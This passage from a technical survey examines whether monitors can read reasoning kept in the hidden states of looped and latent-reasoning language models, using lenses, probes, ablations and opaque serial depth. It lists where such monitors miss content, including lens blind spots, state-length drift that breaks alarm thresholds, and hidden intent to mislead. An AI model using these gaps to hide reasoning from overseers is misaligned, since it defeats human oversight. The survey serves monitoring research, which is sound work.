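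Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, explain much of this by splitting one loop into three parts:

$$h_{t+1} = A\,h_t + B\,e + \mathcal{R}(h_t, e)$$

The matrix $A$ carries over the old state, $B$ brings in the input, and $\mathcal{R}$ is everything nonlinear. If one ignores $\mathcal{R}$, the outcome depends on the spectral radius of $A$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which plays the role of the factor 0.5 in the scalar example. Below 1, the state settles at

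$$h^* = (I - A)^{-1} B\,e$$

which in the scalar case is $x/(1 - 0.5) = 2x$. If $A$ is the identity matrix, every loop adds another copy of $Be$ and the state never settles. Above 1, it explodes.

Some looped models simply add the input to the state, which makes $A$ the identity. In Huginn's design, $A$ is one half of the matrix $W$, and training can push its spectral radius above 1. Prairie and colleagues trained Huginn-type models without normalisation of the residual stream and found that the runs that diverged had a spectral radius of 1 or more. Their model, Parcae, restricts $A$ to a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. They tried five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. The Huginn-type model trained successfully only at the lowest rate, a version with normalisation did so at the two lowest, and Parcae did so at all five.

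The size of the re-injected input $e$ caused a separate problem, in which the error sometimes jumped late in training, after about 170,000 steps. Prairie and colleagues addressed this by normalising $e$ before feeding it in.

Re-injection in Huginn's style therefore stabilises a loop partly because it includes a matrix, $A$, that shrinks the old state. Blayney and colleagues show that in wide networks, a randomly initialised $W$ gives $A$ a spectral radius below 1 (about 0.82 with the common Xavier initialisation). They measured values from 0.24 to 0.52 in trained Huginn and three retrofitted models, although the linear approximation doesn't strictly hold for Huginn because of its normalisation. The shrinking would also erase the prompt if the network didn't supply it again.

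Blayney and colleagues separated the two effects by training small versions of Parcae, all with re-injection, in which they replaced $A$ with a single number they chose. At 0.25, the model stayed stable for up to 128 loops, after training on at most 16. At 1.0, its state kept growing, and its predictions got worse beyond the trained range. So re-injection alone isn't enough to make a loop settle.

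Training also affects whether a model's states settle. Huang and colleagues trained Huginn-type models with five loops, then ran them for 64. This raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by more than 25% when the training signal had passed back through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had passed back through only the last two. A monitor's developers therefore can't infer from a model's architecture alone that its states will settle.

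### Training the same model with and without re-injection

The best evidence on how re-injection affects a language model comes from Part I of Huang and colleagues' study. They trained two pairs of looped models with 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens. The models in each pair differ only in whether each loop receives the input. One pair loops the middle layers, as Huginn does, and the input is the prelude's output. The other pair loops the whole stack, as Ouro does, and the input is the tokens' starting vectors. The table gives scores in per cent.

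| Benchmark | Middle loop, without | Middle loop, with | Whole stack, without | Whole stack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 47.27 | 49.79 | 46.32 | 48.11 |
| BBH-CoT (reasoning from worked examples) | 48.30 | 54.94 | 45.83 | 47.63 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 38.99 | 40.38 | 36.38 | 37.29 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 28.66 | 34.15 | 29.88 | 32.32 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 43.12 | 47.35 | 41.01 | 45.50 |
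| MATH500 (maths) | 32.80 | 29.20 | 20.80 | 19.20 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 62.02 | 59.51 | 54.97 | 55.50 |

On three further benchmarks, scores changed by less than one point in both pairs. Re-injection helped most where the answer depends on details in the prompt, such as worked examples or a program's specification. This fits the idea that later loops can otherwise lose those details. Re-injection made the middle-loop model worse at maths. Huang and colleagues suggest that the state may need to move away from the problem as stated during a calculation, and that re-injection keeps pulling it back. They acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate the mechanism.

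Some of these differences are small. The gain of 5.49 points on HumanEval+ is nine of the benchmark's 164 problems, and the loss of 3.60 points on MATH500 is 18 of 500. Huang and colleagues have not yet repeated the training with other random seeds. The gains on code and on tasks with context are more convincing because they appear in both pairs of models. However, the scores measure only what the models can answer, and the researchers did not check whether the prompt was easier to extract from the hidden states.

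*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) trained each version of its models with three seeds and found that re-injection had almost no effect on accuracy. It tested various kinds of re-injection in looped decision models, some based on small language models such as Qwen3-1.7B. Average accuracy changed by between −0.55 and +0.45 points, while the same model without re-injection varied by 0.65 points from seed to seed. These models ran only four loops, and even the halving loop in the scalar example keeps about 6% of its input after four loops, so re-injection may matter little in a short loop.

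### Other ways to keep the input available

If the old state has a component opposite to the input, adding the input back in partly cancels out. For example, if the re-injected input is $(1, 0)$ and the old state is $(-0.8,\, 0.5)$, the sum is $(0.2,\, 0.5)$, which keeps only a fifth of the input's strength. In Part II, Huang and colleagues prevent this by removing the old state's component along the input's direction before they add the input. The old state in the example then becomes $(0,\, 0.5)$ and the sum $(1,\, 0.5)$, so every loop receives the input at full strength.

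This lowered perplexity by 0.3% to 1.4% compared with Parcae's method. At the largest size, 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy was nearly the same (59.26% against 59.22%), and Parcae's method did better on GSM8K and code. A constant input strength might still be useful for monitoring, because the signal should be the same in every loop, but this hasn't been tested.

Kim, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Source-Centered State Evolution*, keep the input outside the loop altogether. Their network computes a reference state from the input once, called the anchor $h^*$, and the loop works only on the deviation from it:

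$$\Delta_t = h_t - h^*, \qquad \Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + s\,G(\Delta_t)$$

$G$ is the shared block and $s$ a fixed step size. After the last loop, the network adds the anchor back. $G$ maps a deviation of zero to zero, so a state that reaches the anchor stays there. The input affects the result through the anchor and the first deviation, and no loop receives it again. A monitor for this design would have to read $h^*$ as well as $\Delta_t$, because the deviation alone may no longer encode the prompt.

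Kim and colleagues trained models on encyclopedia text with up to eight loops. These are the perplexities of the models with 95.6 million parameters:

| Method | 8 loops | 24 loops | 48 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain re-injection | 117.1 | 128.0 | 145.1 |
| Re-injection of a learned anchor | 98.6 | 109.8 | 128.7 |
| Anchor outside the loop | 96.9 | 107.6 | 125.9 |

Most of the improvement appears in the second row, whose model still re-injects the input in every loop but has the same learned anchor and starting state. Taking the input out of the loop adds only a little. On this text, all three methods get worse beyond the eight loops used in training. On web text that the models had not trained on, extra loops improved the anchor method but made the re-injecting models worse. These models are very small, and the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

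Ordinary transformers have weaker ways of carrying the input to later layers. The residual stream carries the starting vector forward, but that vector's share falls as each layer adds its output. Some designs also link the tokens directly to later layers. For example, nanochat, a small open-source language model whose setup Prairie and colleagues adapted for some of their experiments, uses value embeddings. These are extra lookup tables that supply a fresh vector for each token to the attention heads of later layers. Such a link restores only the token's identity, whereas Huginn's prelude output can also include its context.

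An ordinary transformer also needs such links less because its layers have separate parameters, so one layer can specialise in preserving or restoring what the next one needs. In a looped transformer, the same block has to handle every loop.

### What re-injection costs

Feeding the input back in adds little computation. In the middle-loop models of Huang and colleagues, the hidden state has $d = 1{,}536$ numbers, and each layer's matrices require about $11d^2$ multiplications per token. A loop has twelve layers, so it requires about $132d^2$. Huginn's matrix $W$ has $2d^2$ entries, but the half that acts on $e$ gives the same result in every loop, so the network can compute it once. The other half adds $d^2$ multiplications per loop, an increase of less than 1%. Parcae's diagonal $A$ adds only $d$ multiplications per loop. The network also has to keep $e$ in memory until the last loop, which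 takes one additional vector per token.

Looping itself takes much more memory, because each loop normally stores its own keys and values, the vectors through which later tokens attend to earlier ones. If the states have settled and hardly change between loops, the network can keep only the last loop's keys and values and use them for all loops. With five loops, Huang and colleagues cut this storage to a third, and their best models lost at most 0.4 points of average accuracy. With the same change, one of their models that was trained at a single fixed depth fell from 50.6% to 21.2% on GSM8K.

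Re-injection makes a probe's success harder to interpret. If a probe trained on the state after loop 16 detects that the prompt mentions a boot, it may only be reading the copy of the prompt that arrived at the start of that loop. This wouldn't show that the network had retained that information through the previous fifteen loops. As with Garg's text baselines, a simple check is to train the same probe on $e$ alone and count only the improvement from using the state.

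## What can be read when reasoning stays in hidden states

In latent reasoning, a model keeps its intermediate steps in hidden states and never writes them out, so a monitor has to look for them with probes and lenses. Researchers have tried this on looped transformers and on models that pass a vector from one position to the next instead of writing a word.

### Two lenses on Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn arithmetic questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and told it to answer without writing out steps. They ran sixteen loops of four layers each and read the hidden state at the last position after every layer, using both the logit lens and the coda lens. The coda lens first sends the state through Huginn's coda, the two layers that normally follow the last loop.

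The readings changed abruptly from layer to layer. These are the top tokens in one example:

| Hidden state | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the loop's first layer | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After the loop's fourth layer | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The pattern held across 100 questions. A monitor that applied the logit lens after the fourth layer would have found almost no numbers, although the coda lens revealed them in the same states. In ordinary transformers, the logit lens tends to show a rough guess that later layers refine smoothly. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output must serve both the next loop and the coda.

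They then looked for signs that Huginn works step by step. For 2 * 3 + 1, such a model should reach 6 before 7. In 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, both numbers rose in the ranking within the first few loops, and the final answer ranked above the intermediate result early on. In most examples the order switched around the sixth loop, perhaps because the model was re-evaluating its answer, but nobody has tested this.

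Huginn may do little step-by-step reasoning in its loops, in which case no lens could find any. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and going beyond 32 didn't help. With written reasoning, it got 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under lenient scoring. Lu and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the steps exist in a form their lenses can't detect.

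### Italy in Ouro's loops

Wang and Reid applied the Jacobian lens to looped models and an ordinary transformer. This lens accounts for what later layers do to a state.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 billion | 2.6 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Layers run per token | 64 | 48 × 4 = 192 | 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 |
| Outputs that training scores | Final output | Output after every loop | Final output, after a varying number of loops |

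Researchers fitted the lens to Ouro, a looped model, by treating every run of a layer as a separate layer. A lens aimed at the model's final state produced only punctuation in the first three loops, but lenses aimed at the end of each loop revealed plenty of readable content there. For the boot riddle, these lenses produced "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the first loop and "Italy" from the second loop on.

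Other questions took fewer or more loops. When asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, Ouro had "Paris" as its top token by the end of the first loop. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second loop, but the full answer didn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth.

Wang and Reid then tested whether Ouro carries "Italy" from one loop into the next. They multiplied a second-loop state that contained the concept by the average Jacobian matrix for the path to the third loop. In the result, "Italy" was no stronger than an unrelated control concept, although the actual third-loop state did contain "Italy". Distance alone doesn't explain this, because in Qwen the same kind of matrix carried "Italy" across 39 layers, even though it predicted the whole state less accurately than Ouro's matrix did.

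They attribute this to training, which requires Ouro's output layer to produce a good prediction after every loop. After the third loop, the logit lens already gives the same top token as the final output for 92% of tokens. Each loop therefore converts its conclusions into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop has to compute "Italy" again in its own internal form.

Ouro does not re-inject its input, so the third loop receives only the states that the second loop produced. Whatever it needs to arrive at "Italy" again must still be in those states at some position, whether as clues from the prompt or as the concept in another form. An average linear map fails at the boundary between loops, but a nonlinear decoder might succeed.

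Interventions support the idea that later loops rebuild the content. Wang and Reid repeated the experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues had swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 192 trials:

| Model | Where they swapped the concept | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Middle layers | 80 |
| Ouro | Loops 2, 3 and 4 | 73 |
| Ouro | Loop 2 only | 40 |
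| Ouro | Loop 4 only | 48 |
| Huginn | Near the ends of loops 8, 12 and 16 | 25 |
| Huginn | Near the end of loop 16 only | 25 |
| Huginn | Near the end of loop 12 only | 5 |

When a swap in Ouro's second loop failed, it had usually worked at first. The new answer's median rank was 7 at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, with the old answer back in first place. A swap in the fourth loop alone failed because the old answer was already in first place by then, and the swap raised the new one only to a median rank of 11.

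Removing a concept gave a similar result. Wang and Reid took 42 prompts that Ouro had answered correctly and removed the key concept's direction from the second loop. All 42 answers stayed correct. When they removed the direction from loops 2 to 4, 30 stayed correct. Someone who tested only the second loop might have concluded that Ouro doesn't use the concept. However, the later loops can repair only narrow damage. Removing the ten strongest token directions from each state in the second loop left only 6 of the 42 answers correct.

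The readings can also show an alternative answer gaining prominence and then losing it. Ouro correctly named the Italian lira when asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Wang and Reid counted how often a word was among the main components of a hidden state, across all layers and positions of a loop. "Euro" peaked at 259 in the second loop and then fell to 188, while "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the four loops. Huginn wrongly named the euro, and words for Italy or its currency appeared only 5 times across all its layers. In this case, a monitor could have noticed that the wrong answer came without the intermediate step of identifying Italy.

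Wang and Reid repeated the whole analysis on a version of Ouro trained further on written reasoning. The later loops still undid most changes to the second loop.

### Huginn's two-loop window

In Huginn, a lens works only for about two loops before the point it is aimed at. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", a lens aimed at the end of loop 4 ranked "Tokyo" first in loops 2 and 3, one aimed at loop 8 in loop 7, one aimed at loop 12 in loops 10 and 11, and one aimed at loop 16 in loops 14 and 15. Together, the lenses show that "Tokyo" stayed readable almost from the start. Lu and colleagues did not find a chain of steps in Huginn, and this result is compatible with theirs because "Tokyo" is the answer, while the intermediate step would be "Japan".

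A monitor's developers could still fit one lens and reuse it throughout the network, as long as its distance from the target stays the same. Wang and Reid compared lenses for different loops at the same distance from their targets and found them almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991 (1 would mean that they point in exactly the same direction). When the comparison was off by one loop, the similarity dropped to 0.43.

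Gaps between the lenses can produce misleading trends. With lenses aimed at only four of the sixteen loops, Huginn's states seemed to contain more and more words as the loops went on. The trend vanished when Wang and Reid added a lens for every loop. It had appeared because the later states happened to be closer to a lens's target.

The short range also limits interventions. A swap near the end of loop 16 worked exactly as often as a swap at all three places, but a swap near the end of loop 12 rarely worked. Huginn's low success rate partly reflects its limited ability, since it answered only 28 of the 64 underlying questions correctly without intervention.

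### Weakening and swapping Huginn's input

If "Tokyo" stays readable for fourteen loops, Huginn might be storing it in the state or recomputing it in every loop from the re-injected input. Wang and Reid distinguished these possibilities by changing the input partway through and leaving the state alone.

In one experiment, they multiplied the re-injected input encoding by a factor $\alpha$ from some loop onward. At $\alpha = 0.75$, Huginn still gave its original next token on at least seven of eight prompts. At $\alpha = 0.25$ or less, it did so on none, even when they weakened the input only in the last four of the sixteen loops. When they cut the input entirely from loop 8 onward, the answer's median rank went from 11 in loop 7 to 2,749 in loop 8, and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. This suggests that Huginn had not stored its answer by loop 7, because it should have kept a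 stored answer after the cut.

This collapse could also have happened because Huginn never saw a missing or weakened input in training, so the change broke its calculations. The second experiment is more convincing because the input stays normal. Wang and Reid took three pairs of prompts that differed in one word and replaced one prompt's encoding with the other's midway. They tested both directions and several starting loops, for a total of 30 combinations. Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30, even when the swap began as late as loop 12. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one came close to first place within about four.

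Huginn seems to recompute its answer continuously and to retain information for only about two loops. A monitor that reads only the last loops should find what the current input keeps producing, but it could miss something that Huginn computed briefly in an early loop and then lost.

Wang and Reid explain the breaks in Ouro by its supervision after every loop. They caution against attributing Huginn's continuity and Ouro's breaks to re-injection, which Ouro lacks, because the two models also differ in supervision and training recipe. They studied one pre-trained model of each type, and isolating the cause would require training matched models that differ in a single respect.

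### Contents that lenses miss

Wang and Reid asked the three models to keep lists of words in mind and counted how many words the lens could recover. It recovered 2.4 in Ouro, 1.8 in Huginn and 0.7 in Qwen, which is by far the largest of the three. The count in the original study of Claude models was about 25. When Wang and Reid broke the states down into token directions instead, each of their figures at least doubled. The counts therefore depend heavily on the method and are probably a poor measure of what the models remember.

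Wang and Reid trace the problem to what the Jacobian lens measures, which is how a state affects the output. The lens therefore can't distinguish information the model doesn't hold from information it holds but isn't currently using. If a model stored a plan for later, the plan might not appear in the readout until the model began to act on it.

A lens can also miss steps that the model must be taking. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a looped transformer with 30 million parameters on 2,000 invented facts that link 200 entities. Each question required following a chain of up to ten links. The correct answer first reached the top of the ranking after one loop for the shortest chains and after four for the longest, usually in a sudden jump. None of the intermediate entities met the study's criterion for being readable in any loop. This is one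 author's work on a very small model, and both training runs used the same random seed. It is still a clear case of a model reliably combining several facts while the vocabulary readout shows only the result.

The hidden state kept moving after the answer had appeared, but about 96% of the squared movement only changed the vector's length. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) explains that training can leave a state's length uncontrolled because normalisation removes the length before the output layer scores the tokens. Training that scores only predictions therefore provides no direct signal about length.

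The length can still affect later loops. Let $u_t$ be the state $h_t$ rescaled to standard length. In the loops that Sharma and Vu studied, the block works on $u_t$ but adds its result $b$ to the full state:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + b(u_t)$$

Suppose the block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the state. This turns a state of length 40 by about 14 degrees, but a state of length 40,000 by about 0.014 degrees. The predictions from a very long state therefore hardly change from loop to loop.

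One study trained looped models with 44 and 129 million parameters, scoring the prediction after each of four loops and removing the normalisation between loops. When the output layer rescaled the states before reading them, their average lengths reached about 39,000 and 56,000 respectively. Without the rescaling, the lengths stayed at 44 and 77. A small penalty on length also kept the states short. In the smaller model, running four loops instead of one barely changed perplexity with rescaling (5.59 against 5.58), but improved it from 5.14 to 4.94 without rescaling.

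A lens that rescales states can't detect this drift. A linear probe on the raw state would be sensitive to it, because the probe's score grows with the state's length. An alarm threshold that worked in the first loop could therefore fail in the fourth.

Ouro normalises its states between loops, which prevents this particular drift, but Sharma and Vu confirmed that its output layer is also insensitive to length. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, making the final state ten times shorter or longer left the prediction error essentially unchanged. Their result covers only length, and they leave to future work whether training also fails to control other properties that affect later loops. Those properties could matter more to a monitor.

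### Passing vectors instead of words

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't pick a token at each reasoning step. It takes the hidden state $h_t$ after the last layer and uses it at the next position in place of a token's starting vector:

$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

In Coconut, $g$ returns its input unchanged. In CODI, a successor that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, $g$ is a small two-layer network. After a fixed number of latent vectors, often six, the model switches back to text and writes its answer.

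When reasoning stays in hidden states, a model can carry more information from one step to the next than it could with tokens. A hidden state of GPT-2 Small can hold 12,288 bits (768 numbers of 16 bits each), compared with about 15.6 bits for a token. But a monitor no longer has the text of the reasoning to read.

Coconut and CODI both start from written reasoning. Coconut's training gradually replaces the written steps with latent vectors until no written steps are left. CODI's training teaches one model to reason both in words and in vectors, and aligns the hidden states from the two kinds of reasoning at a key token. Starting from written reasoning could make the vectors easier to read than those of a model that was never trained to write out its steps.

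### Decoding the expected solution

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first tested whether the latent vectors matter. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six latent vectors, then cut the latent reasoning short and checked whether the answer changed.

On two sets of logic puzzles, the models gave almost the same answers without any latent vectors. These puzzles list statements such as "every A is a B" and ask which category something belongs to. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer directly, with latent vectors or with written steps, so that all three modes had the same training. Direct answers scored within 0.4 percentage points of latent reasoning on both sets. The good results in earlier studies probably came more from the training data than from reasoning in vectors.

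On school maths problems, the models did need at least some of their latent vectors. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected solution is

$$10 \times 3 = 30, \qquad 5 \times 8 = 40, \qquad 30 + 40 = 70$$

In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the logit lens gave 30, 40 and 70 as top numbers at successive latent vectors. To check this at scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten highest-ranked tokens at each vector for a complete known solution, requiring each step's input numbers to appear before its result.

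They found such a solution for 65% to 93% of the correctly answered problems, depending on the model. These figures count numbers in the question as available, so the 10 and the 3 need not appear in any latent vector. Without this allowance, the rate was 65% for the Coconut version of GPT-2 and 8% to 17% for the other three models. The latent vectors of those three therefore mostly show intermediate results, and the researcher has to supply the rest of the calculation.

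The search found solutions taken from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, even when counting the best of five random ones, so it isn't loose enough to find a solution everywhere. For problems the models got wrong, it found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases.

A monitor usually doesn't know the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to do without it:

1. Take the highest-ranked whole number at each latent vector as the result of a step.
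2. Look for numbers from the question or from earlier vectors that could produce it. For 30, this might be 10 × 3.
3. Change one of these numbers in the question and run the model again. If Carmen solves 6 crosswords, the 30 should become 60.
4. Link the confirmed steps into a complete solution.

For the Coconut version of GPT-2, this method gave a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. A missing trace might therefore indicate that an answer is unreliable, at least in this model.

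These tests change the question, and that change affects the whole network. They show that the number in the readout tracks the calculation, but the model might still reach its answer in another way. For this reason, Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their evidence correlational.

More direct evidence comes from replacing the vectors. In a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B, the third and fifth latent vectors held the two intermediate results of three-step maths problems. Accuracy did not change when these were replaced with vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate result, but it fell when the replacements came from problems with a different result. Replacing the fifth vector also changed some answers to the value implied by the new intermediate result, though most answers stayed the same. In another test, averaging out the specific numbers in the prompt left the model almost unable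 to answer, and supplying the right latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact prompts. So this model uses the numbers that the lens finds, but it also calculates much directly from the question. The experiment used only 20 problem templates, all with the same number of steps.

### Similar patterns in models without latent reasoning

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether readable patterns are specific to latent reasoning. Its most important comparison is a model that goes through Coconut's training but never passes a hidden state to the next position. Instead, it gets learned placeholder tokens that are the same for every question. If the readable patterns come from passing hidden states along, this model shouldn't have them.

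On maths problems, one model's hidden states matched expected intermediate results more often than CODI's did. A GPT-2 model trained only on written reasoning also showed some of CODI's patterns, while a GPT-2 model not trained for the task showed almost none. In longer solutions, a given latent vector rarely matched the corresponding step in any of the models, which is evidence against the idea that the vectors record the steps in order.

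Hao and colleagues had argued that Coconut searches several paths at once on logic puzzles. Its early vectors spread probability over several categories, and its later vectors narrowed these to the ones that lead to the answer. Aswal and colleagues found the same narrowing in the placeholder model. The pattern reversed when they kept the vectors but changed the order of the training stages.

They then removed the latent vectors or placeholder tokens at test time. Accuracy is in per cent:

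| Model | Logic, with | Logic, without | Maths, with | Maths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, changed training order | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

In maths, the placeholder model had more readable intermediate results than CODI, but removing its extra positions lowered its score by only 5 points, compared with 16 for CODI. How well a monitor can read a position is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. One Coconut model even did better at maths without its latent vectors.

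The readings could still be correct despite the placeholder results. The placeholder model also runs all its layers at the extra positions and can use attention to fetch numbers from the question, so it may well calculate intermediate results there. If a monitor is only checking whether the network has computed 30, it may not matter whether a vector from the previous step helped. But the comparison undermines claims that such patterns reveal a special mechanism of latent reasoning.

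Removing the vectors can fail to reveal their influence, because a model may have another way to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore took the vectors from one problem and inserted them while the model worked on another. In maths, inserting all of them at once moved the output of the Coconut and CODI models strongly towards the first problem's answer. On the logic puzzles, it had no effect. But greatly amplifying the few directions to which the answer was most sensitive did change some of the logic answers, and in the Coconut and placeholder models it changed more of them than amplifying random directions did, so a vector that a model doesn't currently need can still influence it.

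*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the vectors. It compares groups of them with the hidden states of a model that writes out the corresponding steps, finds that the two are very similar, and calls the vectors faithful encodings of the reasoning. Similarity alone can't establish that, because the two sets of states could resemble each other simply because they concern the same problem, whether or not the answer depends on the vectors.

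Aswal and colleagues mostly agree with Dilgren and Wiegreffe on the facts. Both studies find readable intermediate results on maths problems, and both find that latent vectors hardly matter on logic puzzles. The two groups disagree about how much a readable solution is worth. Dilgren and Wiegreffe regard it as a plausible hypothesis that could still help a monitor, while Aswal and colleagues want researchers to establish which parts of a vector affect the answer before interpreting them. The second approach is safer for a monitor that has to explain a model's decision, because a believable but wrong explanation could be worse than none. A monitor that only has to flag likely errors could use a trace that reliably disappears when answers are wrong, even if the model never relies on that trace.

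### Designing latent steps for readability

Developers could also build models whose latent steps are easier to read. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model with a separate decoder that turns its latent steps into written reasoning. On about half of the questions, the decoded text contained every expected intermediate result in the right order, a higher share than for any comparison model. On pairs of questions that differed in an intermediate value, the decoded reasoning usually showed the changed value, and the answer followed that reasoning far more often than in the other models.

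*J-CoT* (2026) has the model pass a set of weights on words in its vocabulary from one cycle of computation to the next, where Coconut would pass an unrestricted vector. A monitor could read those weights directly, but the hidden computation within each cycle remains unrestricted. A word with a large weight could also have an unusual meaning for the model, as could words in the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce.

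### Small models and simple tasks

Most of the evidence on Coconut and CODI comes from models with 124 million to about a billion parameters that use six latent vectors and are trained separately for each task. The maths problems have known solutions made up of a few whole numbers. Such problems are well suited to lenses because an intermediate result such as 30 is a single token, and a researcher can check whether it is right. An intention to mislead a user has no such token, and nobody could list in advance the steps by which a model would arrive at it.

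The little evidence on scale is mixed. Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model changed the share of problems with a confirmed solution by at most 8 percentage points for CODI, but lowered it by up to 49 for Coconut. Two model sizes and two methods are too few to establish a trend.

The training method may matter more than size. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their results may depend on the written solutions that Coconut and CODI learned from, and that models which learn latent reasoning during pre-training could be harder to read. Huginn and Ouro both learned to use their loops in pre-training. Lenses applied to Ouro showed "Italy" on the way to the answer, whereas Huginn showed little sign of intermediate steps. But Ouro's training scored a prediction after every loop, which pushes its states towards words, and Huginn often failed at the tasks it was tested on. These results don't establish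 how readable a much more capable model would be if its developers trained it only to get the final answer right.

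## How much computation happens between readable points

Most current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor can read this text, called the chain of thought, without lenses or probes. But the network also computes between one written token and the next, and none of that computation has to appear in the text. The architecture limits how much the network can compute between tokens. Researchers have proposed a measure of this limit, which became central to a public dispute over OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

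### Why written steps are useful to a monitor

In an ordinary transformer, information can move to later positions and higher layers, but never to lower layers. If layer 40 adds "Italy" to the hidden state at the token "boot", layer 41 can use it there and at later positions, but layer 10 can't use it anywhere. A result can get from the top of the network back to the bottom only through the token the model emits, which becomes an input to the next pass.

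A model can solve the boot riddle in one pass. When a calculation needs more consecutive steps than one pass offers, the model has to write intermediate results into the text. Korbak and colleagues used this argument in 2025 to support monitoring chains of thought, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) made it precise.

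The model also has to use words in roughly the sense a reader would understand them. Pre-training makes this likely, because the model learns to use tokens by predicting what people wrote. Later training that rewards correct answers favors whatever use of tokens helps produce them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this later training has so far shaped chains of thought less than pre-training has, but that this may change if developers do much more of it.

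A readable chain of thought can still leave out any step that fits into a single forward pass. Its tokens show the computation only at intervals, and they needn't explain how the model got from one to the next.

### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much a network can do in one pass by its circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory. Counting layers would be more obvious, but it's unclear what counts as a layer in an unfamiliar design. They break the network down into elementary operations, each of which either combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or applies a simple function to one. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to each other's depth, so summing $n$ numbers takes only $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, or twelve steps for 4,096 numbers.

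Someone then marks certain points in the circuit as readable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through none of them:

$$\max_{u}\;\min_{C}\;\max_{P \in C}\;\text{length}(P)$$

Here $u$ is a readable point, $C$ is a circuit that computes $u$ from the readable points before it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The definition takes the minimum over circuits because many circuits can compute the same function, and a wasteful one shouldn't make a network look deep. The circuit must also be of reasonable size, because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace almost any computation. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so published figures are upper bounds.

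Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

| Part | Longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply, apply ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply, add four numbers, apply ReLU | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The network's total opaque serial depth is 9. If its output feeds into a second copy of the network and nobody can read the number passed between them, the depth is 18. If that number is readable, the depth stays at 9. With a hundred copies in a row, the depth is 900 if none of the numbers passed between copies are readable, and still 9 if all of them are.

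A readable point helps only if every path goes through it. Suppose extra wires carry numbers from the first copy's second hidden layer straight to the neurons of the second copy's first layer, one to each neuron. Each of those neurons must now add two products, which takes one more step. The longest path around the readable number then has $6 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 16$ steps. The monitor can still read everything it could before, but the opaque depth has risen from 9 to 16.

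For Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary transformer from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 11,662 per token at the longest prompt it accepts. Only 340 of those steps depend on the length of the prompt. Other designs scale differently:

| Design | Opaque depth grows roughly with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | layers |
| Looped transformer | layers run per loop × loops |
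| Recurrent network that carries a state from token to token | layers + tokens |
| Coconut and similar models, if their vectors count as unreadable | layers × latent steps |
| Model that reads and rewrites a memory of hidden states | no limit set by the length of the text |

### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points someone marks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they find at that point. The other is to look at what training has optimised that point for. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the second idea into a fixed rule. Under this rule, an output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

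1. The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
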